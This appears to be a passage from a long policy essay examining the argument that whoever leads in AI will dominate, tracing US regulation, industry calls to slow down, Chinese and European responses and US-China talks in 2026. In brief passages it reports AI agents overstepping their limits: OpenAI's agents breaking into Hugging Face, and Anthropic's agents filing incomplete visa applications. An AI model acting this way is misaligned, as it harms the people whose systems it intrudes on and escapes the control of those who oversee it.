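The industry was divided. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. It also reports that an unnamed official dismissed the plan as something wanted by "doomers", people who fear an AI catastrophe. Some officials, however, cited China as a reason to have a review.

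Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order, Executive Order 14409. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) explains that the biggest change was that companies would give the government access for up to 30 days instead of 90. The new text, which Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) prints in full, still rules out compulsory licensing. The race argument had therefore delayed a voluntary scheme by only twelve days, and the campaign against the draft had shortened its review period.

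The order satisfied neither side. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a "fiction" and feared that officials would use it to control other aspects of AI. His concern has some basis, because the administration has since made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models even though there was no licensing law.

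### What would a review cost?

The American lead over China has averaged about seven months. If a compulsory review delayed every American company's releases by 90 days, the lead in released models would fall to about four months. A 30-day review would leave about six. The delay wouldn't grow with each new model, because a company can develop the next one while officials test the last.

An individual company could lose more from a voluntary review. A leading model has typically kept its lead for only about seven weeks, so if a company agreed to wait 90 days, a competitor that hadn't agreed might launch first. Compulsory reviews, which Sacks feared the voluntary ones would become, would solve this problem because every American company would have to wait.

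The case against regulation is stronger when a rule delays research as well as release, especially if AI has begun to automate AI research, because a few months could then matter far more than they do now. A government that stopped its companies from training new models at that stage would also have to judge correctly when to let them resume. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who once advised a Democratic-led Senate committee on AI, called testing the most capable models a "reasonable idea" but thought it could greatly reduce innovation and speed if it took too long.

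Conflicting rules can also be expensive. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, complains that some laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do so. He argues that small businesses suffer most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also doesn't measure how much state laws would reduce America's lead over China.

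Most rules on frontier AI would barely affect small businesses. Fiefia's bill covered only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties applied only to those earning at least $500 million a year. Publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents cost these companies very little compared with training a model.

Some safety rules could protect a lead. SB 53 makes developers describe how they stop people from stealing their models, and better security would make this kind of copying harder. Testing a model before release gives banks and hospitals time to fix weaknesses that foreign hackers might use. A serious accident can also slow a company down more than a rule would. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 because of what its agents had done, without any regulator telling it to.

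Some rules would still burden AI developers. The race argument is much weaker against a duty to report accidents than against a ban on training, yet Trump used it against 90 days of voluntary testing.

### The companies ask to slow down

In July 2025 Sharon Goldman wrote in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) that Trump's AI plan was a victory for people who wanted to develop AI as fast as possible. She predicted that if critics who cared about safety regained their influence, it would probably be "because something goes wrong" and the public pushed back, not because of philosophical arguments. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

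Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's systems, similar to the access its own employees have.

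Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but didn't match the promise, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Altman had written two years earlier that America and its allies must win the AI race, and Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable only that January. Both may still have held the control claim, since someone can believe that the leader in AI will rule and also think that the whole industry is moving too fast to remain in control.

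The companies might have had selfish reasons, since a slower pace would reduce their costs and could benefit those already in front. But OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have taken a less expensive step.

Companies that slow down together may also be breaking the law. Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid this problem, because companies wouldn't need to make a deal.

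Trump responded with the control claim when a reporter at the Irish Open golf tournament asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face stricter regulation. He said that America was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins AI wins." Unlike Putin in 2017, he did not say what the winner would win. According to a Common Dreams opinion piece that recounts the exchange, he also thought critics were raising things that would never happen.

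The next day Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that only China was happy about it. Vance called companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse, which resembles his warning in Paris about big companies seeking protection. In other remarks, transcribed in Grabien's *Trump*, the president said many people think that local opposition to data centres is "China-oriented". Opponents may simply be worried about their electricity bills. Trump used China here to discredit his critics, whereas in May he had used it to argue about the effects of a policy.

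Congress didn't impose a slowdown either. Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly that month.

### A promise of 308 words

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Zuckerberg began thinking about such a pact at a state dinner the previous week, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). The dinner was for China's president, Xi Jinping, whose government agreed during the visit to hold talks with Washington about AI. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg then drafted the accord, and notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but didn't join.

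In the 308-word accord, the companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and chemical or biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to hire independent auditors and to set up a board committee that would read the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no formal way to enforce it, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary.

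The promises could still be useful, because a board that ignores an auditor's written warning could be in a weaker position in court after an accident. But none of the four requires companies to slow AI development, which is what Amodei had asked for. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). He noted that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of one another, which leaves auditors little time.

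Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Its stated purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due early in 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter also covers the possible consequences of excessive regulation, and whether companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about hacks and other breaches.

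Clayton has sounded tougher on the companies than Trump has. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department, he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that companies were responsible for what their products did. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he is considering mandatory incident reports. But he also wants America to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that the president's science advisers will study the risks for the task force. David Sacks, who persuaded Trump to call off the order in May, leads the advisers.

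The race argument hasn't protected companies from existing laws. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI incidents and their safeguards. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the force. He shares Vance's suspicion that AI companies want new rules to keep out competitors, but says he will enforce the old ones strictly.

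### Anthropic's bill and a new Congress

That suspicion gained some support in October, when Politico obtained a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test frontier models and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model, but only if it could foresee that the model might soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

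Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. AI safety advocates told reporters it was weaker than a bill already before Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

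Advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The two had released a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, a ban that would have covered most of Fiefia's Utah bill.

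The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she also wants audits of companies that use AI to build better AI with little human involvement, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

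Even some supporters of regulation now promise to protect America's lead. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. He told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so a three-year freeze on state laws would be too long.

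The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes. Trahan's bill will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

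## How have China, Europe and other states answered the claim?

American politicians who say their country must win the AI race usually assume that China is racing too. China's government certainly wants to lead. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which alarmed Musk. It called AI a new focus of international competition. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

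A country could want all of that without believing premise 4, that a lead in AI becomes power over others. China's later policy is even further from the control claim. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets are 70% penetration of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Jeffrey Ding would probably advise a great power to do much the same.

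Chinese officials also tend to measure success by how many people and firms use AI. According to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, an industry ministry director told a conference in Beijing that more than 30% of large manufacturers now use it. That could mean anything from an automated production line to one office with a chatbot. He also said that companies have developed over 400 models of humanoid robot and that the AI industry has passed 1.2 trillion yuan ($180 billion). If the ministry counts the industry as the 2017 plan did, China has met its 2030 target years early.

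### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reprints the core of his argument. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, he reasons, and the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who promote it stand to gain from the investment and looser rules it is used to justify. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but that it is mostly between American companies.

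*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that a race to AGI has begun, although it acknowledges that the rhetoric has moved in that direction. The historian Niall Ferguson disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), where he counts two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies and the other between the two superpowers.

Some Chinese statements support Ferguson. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The usual translation is "artificial general intelligence", but the phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. In the same sentence, the Politburo called for attention to preventing risks.

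Chinese company leaders are less ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, saying that AGI was now a certainty and only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing over three years. Wu's speech also advertised Alibaba's cloud services, which companies would need to run this AI. But Robin Li of Baidu said in 2024 that AGI was probably more than ten years away, and he has urged Chinese companies to build useful products instead of more models.

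William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think that people who look only at chatbots will miss China's route to AGI. They point to research on AI modelled on the brain and on AI that learns by acting in the physical world. In their view, putting AI into factories and city services might be a way of developing general intelligence, because the systems would learn from experience there. China's industry ministry does plan to support brain-inspired AI and "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change. But this support doesn't show that the government expects AI to decide who rules the world, since governments support many kinds of research without expecting that.

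The emphasis on adoption is also weaker evidence of what Beijing wants than it first appears. American export controls have left China short of advanced chips, so Beijing might be concentrating on using AI widely because it lacks the chips to do anything else. It might change its mind if it had more.

On balance, Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right to doubt the strongest version of the story, that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI to dominate everyone else. There is little public evidence of such a project, though a secret one might not leave much. The evidence is much stronger that China wants to be a leader in AI and to stop depending on American technology.

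Beijing's intentions matter less to the control claim than both sides of the argument tend to assume. If AGI would give its owner power over everyone else, Alibaba could build it for commercial reasons and the Chinese government could then take it over. American companies began in much the same way. But Beijing's intentions matter a great deal to whether China and the United States could agree to hold back, since a government that isn't racing has less to give up.

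China's intentions could also change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. In a trust dilemma, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race, and Chinese officials as well as American voters can read *Winning the Race*.

### Shanghai's rival to the safety institutes

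China has also asked other countries to help write international rules for AI. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the organisation that November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea.

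Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that such proposals are a bid for advantage. They expect China to sign rules and break them, while American courts make American companies obey. They also argue that China is behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They see the new organisation as a rival to the British and American institutes that test frontier models, with Beijing setting its rules.

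Their point about being behind is plausible, and Putin had the same interest in 2017. But a proposal can suit the country that makes it and still be worth accepting. Whether China could cheat depends on what an agreement covers and what inspectors can see. Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could see almost nothing. Their objection, like Charles Ferguson's similar one, is more convincing for software than for the huge data centres that train the largest models.

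Xi's own statements combine competition and caution. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in chips and software and a focus on applications, and said that AI brought unprecedented risks. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quoting the state news agency Xinhua.

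### Europe's fear of dependence

European governments worry that whoever leads in AI will be able to tell Europe what to do, because European hospitals, banks and armies will run on foreign AI. They seldom say that the leader will rule the world. Their version of the control claim requires much less than a decisive strategic advantage, since a supplier only has to be hard to replace to have this power over Europe.

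The US government has already restricted access to American AI in ways that affect Europe. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the department's letter was too vague to show whether export controls applied to using the models or only to the models themselves. A European company that relied on one of those models would have lost access to it because of a letter from an American official to an American firm. Before that, Biden's diffusion rule had limited chip exports to Poland, an EU member.

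*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for preparing for AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The report, published by RAND Europe in December 2025 and reissued in May 2026, says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It quotes Ursula von der Leyen telling a budget conference in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year".

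Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe isn't ready. Their main findings are:

- European companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.
- Europe hosts only 5% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI.
- EU start-ups receive a small share of the world's AI funding, and few of the most talented researchers work in Europe.
- Electricity costs significantly more than in the United States.
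- European firms have probably been somewhat slower than American ones to adopt AI.
- Governments know too little about progress at the frontier, and their AI strategies don't fit together well enough to deal with AGI.

The first figure is surprising, because Chinese models trail by seven months on average, yet China is not usually called a bystander. China is better placed than Europe to catch up, because it has several companies close behind the leaders, a large supply of electricity and a growing chip industry. Niall Ferguson writes that Europe has only one real AI company, France's Mistral, and that its most advanced model ranked 114th on one leaderboard in mid-2026. The ranking exaggerates the gap, since a few companies can fill dozens of places with slightly different models. But a single company with little computing power could easily fall further behind.

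If Europe stays on its present course, Negele and colleagues expect it to face a choice between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline. Refusing foreign AI would leave European firms less productive than their competitors, but relying on it would give foreign governments a way to put pressure on them. The report's main recommendation is comparatively modest. It asks the president of the European Commission to order another report, on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 study of European competitiveness. Draghi took about a year, which would be a noticeable part of the time left if AGI arrives before 2030, as the researchers consider possible.

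Meanwhile, the Commission has started spending. At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, about €150 billion of it from companies and investors. The plan includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced the $500 billion Stargate project, which Dodge and Hochberg say is well behind schedule.

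Europe's gigafactories would also use American chips, at least at first. They would still reduce Europe's dependence, because a foreign government can cut off an online service overnight but would find it much harder to disable chips already installed in Germany. But it could refuse to sell the next generation, and three-year-old chips are not enough to stay near the frontier.

Europe controls one thing that everyone else needs, the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips. Negele and colleagues think Europe's sources of leverage give it only limited influence. One reason is that the United States has so far had a large say in how the Dutch use their leverage, and American pressure has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

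The Dutch government now objects more openly. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that export controls were a Dutch decision, and he opposed an American bill to tighten limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. He and his Chinese counterpart also issued a joint statement supporting stronger multilateral rules on military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. El Balad quotes John Gong, an economist in Beijing, as saying that Europe lacks the capital, talent and energy to build the most advanced AI but doesn't want others to settle the rules without it.

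### Bargain, pool or choose a supplier

Countries without a frontier AI company can try to bargain with those that have one. The United Arab Emirates offered money, land and cheap energy, and in May 2025 it reached an agreement with the United States to build a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Bargaining works best for countries that have something scarce to offer, and it can't remove their dependence on others. Malaysia's data centres, for example, now depend on American export licences for new chips. Countries could instead pool their resources. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that they wouldn't be forced to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the giant cloud companies. But the members of such a group would have to agree on who pays and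 where the data centres go, and each would be tempted to make its own deal with Washington. Most countries will probably end up choosing suppliers. Open-weight models make that choice less risky, because nobody can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded. Such models may be nearly all a country needs for everyday work. They would help much less if superintelligence brought the kind of power that Bostrom described, since its owner would have no reason to give it away.

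### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin talks between their governments. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Misuse by such groups is probably the easiest AI danger for rivals to discuss, because neither has to accuse the other.

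China and the United States held their first round of dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. The Chinese commerce ministry announced it in two sentences, alongside news about tariffs (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

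The United States and China didn't quite agree on what their talks would be about. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), however, announced a "dialogue on artificial intelligence", and the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. China's polite refusal to adopt the term did no harm, but if the two governments need this much care to name a subject, they will find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident.

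The United States and China have agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no date for the channel to start working and didn't explain which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Kyle Chan expects it to cover accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Both spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

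Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law that does this, so Washington can't promise to share information on incidents it may not know about. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack (August 2026) says that the company learned on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had attacked a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing could have spent those days believing that the American government was responsible. A hotline would have helped only if somebody in Washington had known about OpenAI's agents.

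Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council about AI's dangers on 23 September, the day Xi's visit began, according to the Associated Press. The council can in principle pass resolutions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it can't impose anything on the two countries that matter most for advanced AI. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Asked whether talks with Washington would be enough, a foreign ministry spokesman called them one "important pathway" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The Trump administration rejects global rules of any kind.

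Trump repeated this at the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle superintelligence. On the same day, he and Xi reached their most ambitious understanding about AI so far, which goes well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

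The agreement is also very loose. Bessent described it on television, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in a written statement. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Bessent's two descriptions also differ, since most military decisions aren't major operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each attack. A person who has ten seconds to approve a target is "involved" but isn't making much of a decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

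None of these agreements restricts what either country may build. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the government had tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met. Niall Ferguson wants to go much further, to a détente like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, based on arms control for AI. He thinks less competition between the superpowers would also ease the pressure on companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the two countries can go that far. He thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what they can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

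The dialogue could still lead to something stricter. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If their testers used the same methods, each government would better understand what the other meant by a dangerous model. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be awkward for Washington, which asks its developers to submit to testing but doesn't require it.

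The two governments scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng again leading the talks. Both men are also responsible for the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt the discussion of AI. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

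## Did the arguments change opinion and policy, or justify choices already made?

Officials who cite the control claim may have chosen a policy because they believed the claim, or they may have already wanted the policy and found that the claim helped them win support for it. Their speeches would sound much the same either way. Most voters, and probably many politicians, first heard the claim in the news, where it competes with other stories about AI.

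### Race stories and disaster stories

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources, published between 2012 and 2020. To measure how often AI was described as a race, they counted terms such as "arms race", "rivalry" and "Sputnik" near mentions of AI. They compared this description with three others: killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. The race was the most common, with 1,702 uses, and by 2020 it was about as common as the other three combined.

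But of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, only 2.6% contained any of the four stories. Many of the rest were plain financial reporting. The largest source of race language was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, with 380 of the 1,702 uses, compared with 105 in The New York Times. Some of these releases were probably about rivalry between companies, which the search also picked up.

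News coverage of AI changed a great deal after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles published on 18 popular free news sites in the six months before the release and the six months after. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842, and the share that used some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people classified 400 sentences about danger by hand, and AI itself was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, and some of those may have been about extinction.

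Extinction doesn't seem to have dominated the news, though. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used an OpenAI model to sort the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37% mentioned social, economic or environmental harms and 31% mentioned misuse. Only 20% mentioned failures or dangerous abilities of the AI itself, the category that includes extinction. Within that category, right-wing outlets tended to write about catastrophe and left-wing ones about chatbots with weak safeguards. The sample excludes paywalled articles. It also ends before *Winning the Race* and the hacking incidents of 2026, so the balance may have changed.

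Putin's remark about ruling the world shows how a claim can lose its qualifications as it spreads. The Associated Press (2017) report, carried by Fox News, included both his objection to a monopoly and his promise to share. Later writers mostly used only the sentence about ruling the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites it as typical of arms-race rhetoric, and gives the last words as "the leader in the world" instead of "the ruler of the world". *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Social, Economic and Ethical Consequences* (2021) treats it as a sign that "the race is on". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts it right after Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that someone like Putin might deliberately build an AI that seeks power. None of these passages mentions Putin's objection to a monopoly. Sam Altman used the sentence in 2024 to argue for an American-led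 coalition, and in July 2026 TechRadar made it the quote of the day, under a headline that called it "an outlook on geopolitical dominance" (Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*).

These examples don't show how often writers leave the rest out. But both people who warn about an arms race and people who want to win one have spread the sentence.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

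In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). Many critics of the extinction warnings shared the worry that such talk distracts from present harms. If they were right, reading about extinction should make people less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

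*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, either all about extinction, all about present harms or all about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. A control group read no headlines.

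Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also said how likely they thought each outcome was to occur within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it did. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
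| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Researchers usually take values below 0.05 seriously. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they were testing 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, some low values are likely to occur by chance.

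The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms was the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't reappear in June, when the American sample was more than three times as large. The June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

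The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They also did not study ministers, who have to divide up budgets and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential policy agendas can cause documented harms to be overlooked.

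### What do people want their governments to do?

The results of polls about an AI race depend heavily on the wording. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), a survey of American voters and AI experts, asked "How impactful do you think losing an AI race might be for society?" and offered a scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Respondents could not answer that there was no race, or that losing it would be a good thing.

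In mid-2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving "as fast as possible to be the first country" to get extremely powerful AI. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. The wording favours that answer, since only the careful option includes stopping terrorists, and the fast one leaves out what might happen if China got there first.

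A Gallup survey in spring 2025 is more useful, partly because its sponsor was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to keep America ahead in technology. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant weaker rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But about four in five also said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries.

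Most Americans seem to want America to lead in AI, but not enough to give up safety rules for it. They may not have believed they had to choose. They would probably answer differently if told that the rules would make America lose its lead, which is the claim in the race argument. Either way, a politician who cites China when opposing safety rules isn't following public opinion. We can't tell from the polls whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, because the polls were taken at different times and used different questions.

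### Telling influence from justification

Four kinds of evidence can help to show whether an argument influenced a government:

- **Timing.** Officials should have met the argument before they chose the policy. It also helps if they weren't already heading that way.
- **Internal documents.** A private memo is better evidence than a speech, because its author usually has less reason to make the policy sound good.
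- **Officials' accounts.** People who were in the room know things that outsiders don't, but they may exaggerate their own foresight.
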